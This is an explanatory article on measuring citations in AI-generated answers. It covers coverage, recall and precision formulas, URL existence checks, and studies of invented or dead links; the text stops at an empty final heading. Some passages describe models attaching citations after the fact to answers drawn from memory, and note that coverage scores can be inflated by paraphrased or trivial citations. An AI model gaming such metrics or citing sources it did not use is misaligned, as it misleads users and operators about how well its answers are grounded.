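# Citation presence and coverage as runtime signals of grounded model output

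## What a citation in a model's answer is supposed to show

A citation in a model's answer is a marker, usually a number or a link, that ties a stretch of text to a document. Language models can write fluent statements that nothing supports, and readers can rarely spot these from the wording alone. A citation lets readers check a statement against the document. Systems that answer from a company's files or from the web therefore often attach citations, and their operators count them as a sign that an answer is grounded, meaning that it rests on the documents rather than on what the model retained from training. How reliable that sign is depends partly on how the citations were added.

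### How cited answers come about

The basic arrangement is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search component, the retriever, picks passages from a document collection that look relevant to the question. The software places these passages in the model's input, and the model writes an answer, often with inline markers that point to them. According to *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), the retrieved text is meant to reduce the errors that models make when they answer unaided, especially on recent or specialized topics, and the citations are meant to let users verify the answer. The alternative to retrieved text is the model's parametric memory, which is what it retained from training.

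Products insert citation markers in different ways. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes the template that Cohere supplies for its model Command R+. The model predicts which retrieved documents are relevant and which of those it should cite, writes the answer without citations, and then writes it again with them. Anthropic's developer guide *Citations* describes a procedure for Claude models that relies more on ordinary software. The system splits each plain-text document into sentences, the model marks the sentences it cites in a fixed format, and the software turns those marks into quoted text with an exact position in the document.

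An assistant with web search uses the open web as its collection, and the model determines whether to search and what to search for. According to OpenAI's documentation, a model can run a search, open a page and look for text within it. The answer includes annotations with the address and title of each cited page and the citation's position in the answer. Google describes much the same sequence for its Gemini models, with each annotation linking a span of the answer to a web address.

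*What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) sent 651 questions, 13 times each, to a small OpenAI model with web search enabled and recorded what the searches returned. All 22,315 web addresses that the model cited had come from its own searches. When the model did not search, separately collected answers to the same question had no citation in 83.1% of cases, compared with 7.1% when it did.

Deep research agents search and read in many steps and then write a long cited report. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a common pipeline in which a planning agent breaks the objective into sub-tasks, other steps run the tools and gather material, a synthesis step turns the material into a narrative, and a reviewer agent criticizes the draft. The reviewer often works from the same evidence as the writer, so it can catch a contradiction inside the report and still miss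 that the evidence was weak. Citations may be added very late. In the design Anthropic published for its research feature in *How we built our multi agent research system*, a lead agent sends out sub-agents to search and combines what they find. After the research has ended, a separate "CitationAgent" goes through the documents and the report to find places for citations.

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) calls this second pass post-hoc citation and contrasts it with generation-time citation, in which the model writes text and markers together. The paper compares four methods of each kind, nearly all built on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. On FEVER, a collection of claims for fact-checking, the most precise generation-time method reached 94% correctness but included only 27% of the citations in the reference data, while post-hoc citation reached 75%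 correctness and included 74% of the citations. The number of citations in an answer therefore depends on how they are attached as well as on the evidence. *C²-Cite* (2026) describes another family of post-hoc methods, which trace sources after the text is written by using signals inside the model, such as its attention patterns.

Post-hoc citation can also be applied to text that no model wrote. The service described in Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* takes any finished text, by a person or a machine, and up to 200 reference texts, and returns citations for the sentences that the references support. Someone could write a paragraph from memory, submit it with a folder of documents, and get it back with citations to documents they had never opened.

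### Five questions about one answer

In an invented example, a visitor asks an assistant about museum tickets, and the assistant replies, "The Varnby Museum is free for visitors under 18 [1]. It closes on Mondays." The marker points to a page of ticket prices on the museum's website.

The answer contains a citation, but it makes two claims, and only the first has a citation marker. A claim is one checkable factual statement. Citation coverage is the share of claims needing a citation that have one, so here it is one half. Not every sentence needs a citation. Google Cloud's service, for example, exempts phrases such as "Here is what I found." The cited claims also may not be the ones that matter. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a user who asked how long a character in the novel *The Choice* was in a coma. The answer had five citation markers on the word "novel" and on the book's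 title, but none on "three months", which was all the user wanted to know.

A citation is supposed to show that its source exists. The marker in the museum answer may lead to an address the model made up for a ticket page the museum never had. Early versions of ChatGPT, which had no retrieval, commonly produced broken links and invented titles and authors. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) points out that a system that can cite only from a fixed collection cannot invent an address. Commercial systems, however, may write addresses from parametric memory. The 22,315 retrieved addresses come from a single company's model, so an operator cannot assume that another product behaves the same way. An earlier version of Anthropic's guide described its citations as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents",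 which promises only that the cited sources exist.

A citation should also show that the source supports the claim, meaning that the cited passage, read alone, backs it. Suppose the ticket page is real, but the age limit on it is 16. The citation is present and the source exists, but the source doesn't support the claim. One reason this happens is that search components commonly rank passages by similarity of topic. Rasheed and colleagues note that a claim that a treatment reduces a symptom will bring up papers on that treatment and symptom, whether those papers confirm the effect, refute it or concern something else. They cite ChemCrow, a chemistry agent that planned correct syntheses but attributed the reaction conditions to papers that had used different catalysts or starting materials. A source may also support only part of a claim. Google Cloud counts the sentence "Google was founded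 by Larry Page and Sergey Brin in 1975" as wholly ungrounded because the year is wrong, even though the names are right.

A model may not have used the page it cites, even when the page supports the answer. If an answer says that a museum offers free entry to everyone under 18, and the cited page agrees, the model may still have learned the fact in training and attached the page afterward. This is called post-rationalization. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that cites a document containing the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin". The model may have drawn on that sentence, or it may have had "Berlin" in memory and found a match. The output is identical in both cases, so inspecting the answer and the document can't show which happened. If the museum later lowers its limit to 16 and updates the page, a model that draws on the page will change its answer, while a model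 that draws on memory may keep answering 18 and citing a page that now contradicts it.

A model can also use a source without citing it. OpenAI gives developers a separate list of every URL the model consulted, which is often longer than the list of citations.

A claim can be false even when the cited source supports it. The museum may have ended free entry last month and left the old prices online. The model then drew on a real page that supports the claim, but the visitor's teenage children still have to pay. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) criticizes existing support checks for a related omission, because they examine only the link between answer and source and not whether the source was suitable for the question. An answer based on a ticket page that nobody maintains can therefore pass a support check.

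The questions are ordered by what a checker needs to answer them. The order is not strictly logical, since a true claim can carry an invented source and a passage can influence a sentence it does not support. Counting citations takes only the text of the answer. Checking that a source exists takes access to the collection or the web, and checking support takes the passage itself plus a verifier, a model or program that judges whether a passage supports a claim. Testing use requires running the model again under changed conditions or looking inside it, and checking truth may require evidence from outside both the answer and its source. *ProvenAI* (2026) similarly separates three of these questions. It scores the answer against a known correct one, compares the titles of the cited documents with those of the expected ones, and separately removes each document from the input to see whether the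 answer or its citations change.

### Support, use and the word "faithfulness"

The usual standard for a citation has been that the source supports the statement. The best-known version of this standard is Attributable to Identified Sources, which Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues at Google Research proposed in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) as a common test. Researchers working on summaries, dialogue and table descriptions had until then each used their own criteria to measure unsupported statements. A statement *s* passes the test for source passages *P* if an ordinary hearer would affirm "According to *P*, *s*" once the statement's context is filled in. For example, "He was 25 years old" becomes "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released". A short biography with Harrison's birth date and the album's release date supports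 this statement, since the hearer can do the subtraction. Human raters first judged whether they could understand the output without seeing the source, because raters who can see the source tend to use it to repair unclear sentences. They then saw the source and judged whether it supported all of the information in the output. The test deliberately does not assess whether the statement is true. It takes the source as given and leaves the source's quality to other measures.

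Later papers often call this property "faithfulness". *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) uses "faithfulness gap" to describe a correct answer whose citations do not support its claims. *Verified Misguidance* classifies the question of support as "citation faithfulness". *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (2025) uses "faithfulness evaluation metrics" to measure whether sentences accurately reflect the sources they cite, and distinguishes this from coverage.

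Wallat and colleagues took the word "faithful" from research on explaining models' decisions, where a faithful explanation reflects the process behind the output. They call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also had a causal influence on the statement. *How Do LLMs Cite?* and *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) follow this usage. The latter describes a citation that is "correct and unfaithful at the same time", which would be a contradiction under the other usage.

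The double meaning matters when choosing a tool, because a product with a high "faithfulness" score may have passed a support check without ever being tested for whether the model used the sources it cites. It also explains an apparent conflict over post-hoc citation. Saxena and colleagues recommend it as the first choice for high-stakes work because it gave wider coverage with competitive correctness. Wallat and colleagues call it unfaithful by design because a citation added in a separate, later step cannot reflect how the model arrived at the answer. Both can be right, since Saxena and colleagues measured whether the citations fit the answer, while Wallat and colleagues ask where the answer came from.

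From here on, "support" means only that the cited passage backs the claim, and "causal faithfulness" means that the passage both supports the claim and influenced the model in producing it. Definitions of "grounded" vary. In Google's documentation for web search, a successfully grounded response is one that comes with annotations linking it to search results. Google Cloud calls a text perfectly grounded only if the references entail every claim in full.

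### Why operators count citations

Few services can have a person check that the sources support each answer before the user sees it. They rely instead on runtime signals, which are quantities that a program computes for each answer while the system is in use, without human labels. Citation presence and coverage are among the easiest to compute. A program can find citation markers almost instantly without consulting any source, although measuring coverage also requires a way to decide which sentences need a citation.

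More thorough checks take longer, though not always much longer. *CiteCheck* (2026), a tool for finding invented references in scientific text, took an average of 8.72 seconds to look up each reference, not counting the time for a model to judge the match. Looking up fifty references one after another would take over seven minutes at that rate. Checking whether passages support an answer can be much faster if the passages are already available. Google Cloud says its service takes less than half a second, which is fast enough for a chatbot to use it on every answer, but the result is a verifier's estimate and can be wrong.

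The count is a proxy, measured in place of something harder to measure, and it is useful as long as the two move together. The figures in *What Drives AI Citations?* indicate that citation presence tracks whether the system searched at all, which matters to operators, so a sudden rise in answers without citations would be worth investigating. The count is a much weaker proxy for whether the cited source supports the answer, because the museum answer has one marker whether the age limit on the ticket page is 18 or 16.

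An operator can use such a signal as a gate or as a monitor. A gate blocks, retries, edits or withholds an answer according to the signal, while a monitor records the signal for later review and leaves the answer alone. The system in *Grounded Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Drafting of Radiology Impressions Using Case-Based Similarity Search* (2026), which drafts radiology reports from similar past cases, has both. Its monitor computes the fraction of expected case markers that appear in a draft and records missing ones for error analysis. Its gate uses similarity scores rather than citations, and prevents the system from writing a draft when the most similar past case scores below a set threshold.

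Other designs check the citations themselves. The research assistant in *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (2025) rejects any citation whose identifier does not appear in the evidence gathered during the session, and software can abort and retry a step whose output departs from the required format. Anthropic advises developers extracting data from documents to make a simpler check, that each field has a value and at least one citation, because the interface guarantees neither. It also warns that a prompt asking only for structured data may produce few citations or none. The format of the request can therefore lower the citation count even when the input documents and the correct output values stay the same.

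## Counting citations and computing coverage

To compute citation coverage, a program splits the answer into claims, identifies which claims need a citation, finds the citation markers, matches each marker to one or more claims, and calculates the share of claims needing a citation that have one. The conventions for splitting, identifying and matching vary between papers and products, so two well-written programs can report very different coverage for the same text.

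The usual formulas come from two papers. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defined citation recall and citation precision for an audit of four AI search products, with human annotators as judges. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark that computes similar measures automatically, using a verifier instead of annotators.

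### Splitting the answer into claims

Both papers count by sentence, except that ALCE counts each item separately when the answer is a list. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a sentence may hold several claims, as in "Cups can be made of glass[1] or plastic[2]", and leave finer counting to later work. Counting by sentence tends to overstate coverage, because one marker counts for every claim in the sentence. It can also understate recall, because a sentence with four supported claims and one unsupported claim counts as unsupported.

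Many later systems use a language model to break the text into claims. The model must sometimes reword the text as well as split it, so that each claim makes sense on its own. For example, a verifier can check "It closes on Mondays" only if the model replaces "it" with the name of the museum. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, an answer about penguins has a citation on the single word "tallest", which stands for the claim that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world.

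If a splitter leaves a compound statement whole, the verifier may accept it on evidence for only part of it. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) lists this among the recurring errors of its own system. If a splitter keeps several versions of the same claim, that claim gets extra weight. *DecMetrics* (2025) criticizes an existing score that counts supported claims for this reason, since a model could raise it by paraphrasing itself. Repetition can inflate coverage too. If an answer has citations for 5 of its 10 claims, its coverage is 50%, and repeating one of the cited claims five more times, with its citation, raises coverage to 10 of 15, or 67%.

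No single splitting method suits every verifier. According to *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025), earlier studies found that the choice of method affects the results of the support check but does not consistently improve them across verifiers of different strength. Replacing the splitter is therefore likely to change the coverage figure even if the answers stay the same.

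### Deciding which claims need a citation

Liu and colleagues count every statement about the external world, including obvious ones such as "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. They exclude only statements about the system itself and questions to the user. ALCE counts every sentence, because almost all the sentences its models produced needed a citation. An answer with four cited sentences and a one-sentence polite opening therefore has 80% coverage under ALCE.

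*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training deep research agents, uses a language model judge to check whether a claim needs a citation, but only when the claim has none. If an operator computed coverage the same way, every cited claim would count, including those that need no citation. Suppose an answer has eight claims that need citations and four of them have one, for coverage of 50%. Adding citation markers to four trivial remarks would inflate coverage to 8 of 12, or 67%.

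Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, argue for citing more selectively, because too many citations also burden the reader. To learn which sentences people want cited, they took 6,000 Wikipedia sentences that editors had tagged for problems such as vague wording or unsourced medical claims, and sorted them into eight categories. They then showed people pairs of sentences from different categories and asked which sentence should get the citation. In all, 402 participants judged 3,000 pairs, of which 2,596 remained after the researchers removed those with broken sentences.

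The participants preferred medical sentences to every other category, choosing them in 75.9% of pairings with vague sentences and 57.3% of pairings with jargon. They also chose sentences containing numbers 61.9% of the time. Eleven language models matched the participants' choices in 50.0% to 62.7% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. All of them chose sentences with numbers less often than people did. GPT-5 came close at 61.6%, but Mistral Small chose them only 48.0% of the time. Most models also strongly preferred sentences that Wikipedia editors had marked "citation needed", which Ando and Harada attribute to the models' training data.

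These results can help rank claims, but they can't determine which claims need a citation, since choosing between two sentences doesn't show whether either needs one. Only one person judged each pair, so it is unclear how often two people would agree, and 62.7% could be close to the best possible score or far from it. The paper says people typically demand citations for personal names, but its participants chose sentences with names only 51.7% of the time. The evidence is stronger for medical claims and numbers, so an operator who counts only some types of claims should probably include these.

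### Finding the markers and attaching them to claims

If the model writes its citation markers as ordinary text, a program has to search for their pattern. OpenAI's guide to citation formatting recommends a marker made up of an opening character, the word "cite", a source identifier and a closing character, and supplies code that extracts the identifiers and their positions. One marker can hold several identifiers, so there may be fewer markers than citations. OpenAI also warns that unfamiliar formats lead to more citation errors. A program that recognizes only well-formed markers will miss the others, which lowers measured coverage for reasons unrelated to evidence.

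It can also be hard to tell which words a marker covers. Liu and colleagues assign it to the sentence in which it appears, but note that a marker after two statements could cover both or only the last. In OpenAI's guide, one prompt template places citations at the end of the paragraph and another places them at the end of the supported sentence. A model following the paragraph template may write four sentences and one marker, which gives sentence-level coverage of 25% even if the source supports all four. Both templates also put the marker after the punctuation, so a program that splits the text at each full stop will assign the marker to the following sentence.

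Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) use a more lenient rule in *DeepScholar-Bench*, a benchmark in which systems write the related-work section of a research paper. A sentence gets credit if the sources cited in it, or in a set number of sentences before and after it, support all of its claims. This suits academic prose, where one citation often covers a whole passage, but it also credits sentences that have no citation of their own.

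To see how much these conventions matter, suppose the museum assistant from the earlier example writes: "The Varnby Museum is free for visitors under 18 [1], opens at ten and closes on Mondays. Adults pay 12 euros [1]. The café is on the ground floor. Enjoy your visit!" The text has four sentences and five claims about the museum.

| What the program counts | What a marker covers | Cited | Coverage |
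|---|---|---|---|
| Every sentence | Its sentence | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Sentences about the museum | Its sentence | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| Claims about the museum | Only the claim before it | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| Claims about the museum | Every claim in its sentence | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| Claims about prices and opening times | Every claim in its sentence | 4 of 4 | 100% |

All five rules are defensible, but they produce coverage figures from 40% to 100%. A coverage figure therefore means little without the rule used to calculate it, and a threshold chosen under one rule will not be valid under another.

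### What structured citations guarantee

Several model interfaces now return citations as data alongside the text, so a program no longer has to search the text for citation markers. The interfaces differ in how clearly they indicate which words a citation covers.

Anthropic's interface returns an answer as a series of text blocks, each of which can have its own list of citations. In the documentation's example, "the grass is green" and "the sky is blue" are separate blocks that cite different passages of the same document, although both are in one sentence. A block may contain only part of a claim. When a developer asks for a list of fields, the cited block may contain only the value "green", and according to the guide, developers should attach its citations to the full line. Citations to plain text give character positions, while citations to PDFs give only page numbers. The model cannot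 cite scanned pages that have no extractable text, so a claim based on such a page may lower coverage even when the page supports it.

In Google's web search example, a single annotation covers the sentence "Spain won Euro 2024, defeating England 2-1 in the final", which makes at least two claims, the winner and the score. Google's cloud reference page *GroundingMetadata* describes similar annotations that give each span's start and end in bytes. Accented letters usually take more than one byte, so a program that reads these positions as character counts will mark the wrong words in a French answer. The format also has a field for the confidence, from 0 to 1, that a source supports the text, but this field is empty for Gemini 2.5 and later models.

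OpenAI's interface requires more work from the developer because its citations don't mark where the cited claim begins. A web citation gives the start and end of the citation itself, and a file citation gives only the point where it should be inserted. The program therefore has to use a rule based on sentences or paragraphs to find the claim.

Anthropic's guide describes its citations as "the exact passages that support each claim", but Anthropic guarantees only that the cited passages exist, and its sample code for developers repeats this guarantee. Structured data make coverage easier to compute, but they don't make a high figure more meaningful.

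### The four formulas

Let *n* be the number of claims that need a citation, *c* the number of those that have at least one, and *s* the number that their cited sources fully support. Let *m* be the total number of citations, and *p* the number of citations that support the claim they are attached to. Then, for one answer:

- citation presence = 1 if *m* is at least 1, and 0 otherwise
- citation coverage = *c* / *n*
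- citation recall = *s* / *n*
- citation precision = *p* / *m*

Presence, averaged over many answers, is the share of answers with at least one citation. Liu and colleagues explain that recall should be measured alongside precision because a response that cited every page on the internet for each statement would have high recall, but most of its citations would be irrelevant.

Precision is hard to define because a citation may support only part of a claim. Liu and colleagues give the example "Health benefits of cycling include improved cardiovascular health[1] and lowered cholesterol levels[2]", where each source supports one of the two benefits. They count both citations as supporting because the sources together support the whole sentence and neither does so alone. ALCE approximates this rule with a removal test, which counts a citation as irrelevant if it doesn't support the sentence by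 itself and the remaining citations still support the sentence.

The two rules can give different results. Suppose a third source repeats the point about cholesterol. All three citations count under the rule of Liu and colleagues, so precision is 100%. Under ALCE's test, either cholesterol source can be removed without loss, so both are irrelevant and precision drops to 33%. Large differences also occur in practice. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scored the same outputs with ALCE's formulas and its own revised ones. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, precision was 39.5% under ALCE's formulas and 72.3% under the revised ones, while recall barely changed, from 23.7% to 26.1%. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) uses a looser definition, in which full or partial support counts toward precision but only full support counts toward recall.

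The word "coverage" also varies in meaning. In *DR³-Eval* (2026), citation coverage is how many of the documents needed for a question are cited in the report. In *DEER* (2025), evidence coverage is the share of all claims that are verifiable with external evidence. Patel and colleagues' claim coverage is a form of recall, since the sources must support the sentence. *DeepTRACE* (2025) measures "citation thoroughness", the number of accurate citations divided by the number of statement-source pairs in which the source supports the statement. An answer that cites one good source for each claim can therefore score poorly if several of its other sources also support those claims.

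### Why coverage caps recall

A claim without a citation has no cited source to support it, so it cannot count toward recall. ALCE's formula makes this explicit by giving such a statement a score of 0. The supported claims are therefore always a subset of the cited claims, and as long as the answer has at least one cited claim, recall splits into two factors:

*s* / *n* = (*c* / *n*) × (*s* / *c*)

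Recall equals coverage multiplied by the share of cited claims that are supported. That share is at most 1, so recall cannot exceed coverage. The table compares two systems whose answers each contain 20 claims that need a citation.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with a citation | 12 | 20 |
| Claims that their sources support | 11 | 11 |
| Coverage | 60% | 100% |
| Share of cited claims that are supported | 92% | 55% |
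| Recall | 55% | 55% |

For system A, we can tell from coverage alone, without opening any sources, that recall is at most 60%, so at least eight claims lack support from a cited source. For system B, recall could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, so coverage doesn't narrow the range at all. Low coverage is therefore evidence of a failure, but high coverage alone doesn't show whether the cited sources support the claims.

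System A's eight uncited claims may be true, and may even come from the retrieved documents. A reader can at least see that they have no citation, whereas all nine of system B's unsupported claims have citations that make them look checked. Liu and colleagues combine precision and recall into citation F1, their harmonic mean. If each cited claim has exactly one citation, system A scores 69% and system B 55%, even though system B has higher coverage.

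Coverage still helps to locate a problem. Liu and colleagues illustrate their formulas with two three-sentence answers that both have 33% recall and 67% precision. In the first, two sentences have citations but only one is supported, so coverage is 67%. In the second, only one sentence has citations, and they support it, so coverage is 33%. The operator can use this difference to decide whether to look first for bad citations or missing ones.

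The cap holds only if both ratios use the same claims and the same rule for attaching markers. Patel and colleagues sometimes count a neighboring sentence's citation toward a sentence that has no marker, so their score can exceed coverage counted sentence by sentence.

Multiplying coverage by the share of cited claims that are supported also gives recall when claims are totaled across answers, but generally not when the two rates are averaged. For example, two answers might have ten claims each. In the first, all ten are cited and five of those are supported. In the second, two are cited and both are supported. Average coverage is 60% and the average share of cited claims with support is 75%, which multiply to 45%, but actual recall is 7 of 20, or 35%. Adding up the claims before dividing gives the correct 35%, since 12/20 × 7/12 = 7/20.

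*APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a longer version of this multiplication, also to pooled counts. In this benchmark, AI agents search computer logs for traces of a simulated attack and cite the records that prove each step. The formula separates the evidence that the logs contain, the evidence that the agent's searches return, and the evidence that the report cites. Of the attack steps that the logs could prove, agents across eleven models retrieved sufficient evidence for an average of 44.3%, but their citations supported only 25.0%.

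The results also show that an operator who watches only the overall rate would miss most of the changes in support for individual steps. When the agents had only the logs from individual computers, but not those from the network, the share of provable steps that the citations supported fell by 1.6 percentage points. Yet 35.5% of the steps that had been supported with the full logs lost that support, even though the remaining logs could still prove them.

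### Citations that inflate the figures

These ratios give every citation or claim equal weight, whether or not it matters to the user. The earlier answer about *The Choice* had citations only on the word "novel" and on the title, which came from the user's question. Counted by sentence, its coverage is 100%. If the cited documents confirm that *The Choice* is a novel, precision for the cited words is also 100%. If a program counts only claims that add something to the question, the answer makes one claim, which has no citation, so coverage is 0%. Wallat and colleagues warn that common measures average over all citations, so many low-value ones can heavily skew the result.

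Raw counts are even easier to inflate. *DEER* includes a score for the number of supporting citations in a report, which rises by one point for every ten citations, up to ten points. A citation for a fact that nobody doubts adds as much to that score as one for the report's main finding.

How a metric treats missing citations can also inflate an average. *DEEPRUBRIC* computes precision claim by claim and gives an uncited claim a full score of 1, because it has no irrelevant citation. Average precision can therefore rise as citations disappear, so the method also computes a recall score that accounts for whether the claim needed a citation. Liu and colleagues instead divide by the number of citations, so uncited claims do not affect precision.

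An operator can limit the inflation by merging repeated claims and leaving out those that only restate the question. The operator can also record separately whether the claim that answers the question has a citation, which is more useful than the average for the user who asked about the coma.

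## Checking that the cited source exists

A coverage score can include citations to sources that don't exist, so an operator also has to check that each source is real. If a system can cite only documents from a fixed collection, a program can compare each citation with a list of those documents. The open web has no complete list, so a program checking web citations has to request each address and interpret the response.

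### Comparing identifiers in a closed collection

Kabra, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *EvidenT*, describe an assistant that answers employees' questions from a company's internal documents. In a month-long pilot with 55 users, it sometimes wrote plausible addresses that matched none of the documents its search had retrieved. To measure this, let *C* be the set of documents an answer cites and *R* the set retrieved for it. Then, for one answer:

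- hallucination = 0 if every member of *C* is in *R*, and 1 otherwise

The researchers ran about 500 queries from the pilot through two Llama models. When the prompt asked for citations, 31% of the smaller model's answers and 18% of the larger model's cited something outside the retrieved set. When the prompt asked for a citation after every sentence, the figures were 54% and 23%. The researchers' pipeline has the model copy out passages, keeps only those whose wording matches a retrieved document, and has the model write the answer from what remains. None of its answers cited anything outside the set. These figures are shares of answers, so an answer with one citation outside the set counts the same as an answer with ten.

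This test is stricter than a test of existence. A model may cite a real page of the company's wiki that appeared in its training data or earlier in the conversation but not in the search results. Checking the citation against the whole collection as well would distinguish such a page from an invented one. Both checks are almost instant and give a definite result, as long as the program first removes harmless differences between addresses, such as tracking codes. Neither check shows that the model cited the right document. The pilot assistant also cited real documents that did not contain the text attributed to them, which Kabra and colleagues call citation drift.

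### Separating dead addresses from invented ones

For the open web, Delip Rao, Eric Wong and Chris Callison-Burch set out a procedure in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. It has three steps:

1. The program requests the page's headers, or the full page if the server refuses that kind of request. It identifies itself as an ordinary browser, because many sites block automated visitors.
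2. If the server returns an error code, or if the connection fails or times out, the address counts as non-resolving. The exception is code 403, "forbidden", which sites often send to programs for pages that people can open.
3. For each non-resolving address, the program asks the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, for a saved copy from any date. If there is one, the page existed and the address is dead. If there is none, the address counts as invented.

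Suppose the museum assistant cites a ticket page that returns code 404, "not found". A copy archived last year would show that the page once existed. If the archive has no copy, the model probably made up the address. Developers can reduce dead addresses by updating the search index more often, and invented ones by letting the model cite only addresses that its search returned.

### How often addresses fail

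Rao and colleagues applied the procedure to two sets of addresses. They say the first contains 53,090 addresses from answers to 100 research questions in Chinese and English, but the ten systems they report on account for only 23,269.

| System | Addresses | Non-resolving | Invented | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
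| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

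For four OpenAI models, the archive had no copy of any of the failed addresses. A system that cites real search results should occasionally cite a page that has since disappeared, so Rao and colleagues suspect that these models wrote some addresses without relying on what their search returned.

The paper also reports that deep research agents invented 10.7% of the addresses they gave, compared with 4.8% for models with ordinary search. However, Google's agent supplied 73% of the agents' addresses, and OpenAI's agent invented only 3.5% of its own, which is below the average for ordinary search. The gap therefore reflects Google's agent more than deep research agents in general.

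The second set has 168,021 addresses from three models' answers to experts' questions in 32 fields. For this set, the paper reports only the share of addresses that did not resolve, which was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers took the addresses from the search data in each provider's interface. For the OpenAI and Anthropic models, that data can include pages the model found but never cited, so the rates partly measure the search engines.

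The share of addresses that did not resolve ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Differences between models were larger. In medicine, Claude's rate was 17.4%, its highest in any field, while GPT-5.1's was 7.1%, below its average. An operator of a medical assistant would therefore learn little from the field's average and should measure the rate for the product it uses.

### Citing more does not help

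Rao and colleagues found that systems that consulted more sources did not cite more reliable ones. In the second set, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the fewest addresses per question, 10.7, and the lowest failure rate. GPT-5.1 had 46.4 and about twice the failure rate. Google's deep research agent gave 113 addresses per question and had the highest rate of invented addresses in the first set.

These comparisons are between different products, which differ in much more than the number of citations. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating the effect by varying how much the same model could search. They set limits ranging from 2 to 150 tool calls per report for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The share of working links stayed above 92% at every limit and showed no clear trend for either model as the limit rose.

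Even at a constant failure rate, an answer with more citations will contain more bad ones. Google's agent cited 113 addresses per question and invented 13.3% of them, or about 15 per report. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) found that newer open models working without search fabricated more references per response, even where the rate of fabrication had not risen, because they cited so much more.

### Letting the model check its own addresses

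Rao and colleagues packaged a simplified version of their procedure as *urlhealth*, an open-source tool of 83 lines of code. The tool looks for an archived copy only after a 404 response and labels other errors "unknown". The researchers gave it to three models answering 435 of the experts' questions, so that each model could test its addresses and replace the bad ones before finishing.

The share of addresses that did not resolve fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The size of the improvement is uncertain because another table in the paper lists 2.4% of the addresses GPT-5.1 proposed as invented or dead. The experiment measured only whether addresses worked, and a model may replace a broken address with a working one that is less relevant to the claim.

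A weaker model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged, sometimes for up to 14 rounds. In its final answers, 7.5% of the addresses did not work. An operator can avoid relying on the model to act on the results by running the same check in ordinary software after the model writes its answer.

### Addresses that a program cannot classify

In the self-correction experiment, *urlhealth* could not classify 10.3% of Gemini's addresses, 19.7% of GPT-5.1's and 20.2% of Claude's. Rao and colleagues opened a sample of 600 such addresses in an automated browser. Of these, 32% showed a normal page, 57% led to a paywall, a bot check or a similar barrier on a working site, and 11% were dead.

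The researchers therefore describe 89% as "live or blocked". This is better evidence that the sites exist than that the pages do, because a site may block a request before looking for the page. An invented address on a publisher's site could be blocked just as a real one would be. Academic publishers account for many of the blocked addresses, so scholarly citations are among the hardest to check this way.

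Assumptions about blocked addresses can change the results considerably. Reddit made up 18.2% of GPT-5.1's addresses in the larger set, and it limits how many requests a program can make. The researchers counted all the Reddit addresses as working because the ones they tried individually worked. If they had counted them all as failures, GPT-5.1's failure rate would have been 26.7% instead of 8.5%.

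The success rate also depends on the program that fetches the pages. *Verified Misguidance* retrieved usable text from 58.3% of 396,670 cited addresses, partly because sites blocked its program and because the program could not process formats such as PDF. Forums and question-and-answer sites failed most often, which halved their share of the sources available for further checks. An operator who discards every citation that a program cannot open will therefore lose more of some kinds of source than others.

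Errors in reading the citation can cause false alarms too. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) reported that 17.0% of citations in 50 published survey papers led to no identifiable work. For the second version, İlter reread the references from the papers' source files and found that 13 of 9,012 (0.14%) were fabricated. The original program had extracted text from PDFs and often included text that came after a DOI, a publication's permanent identifier, which made valid DOIs look invented. The corrected audit puts failed lookups in a separate category and never counts them as evidence that a work does not exist.

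### Measurements of newer models

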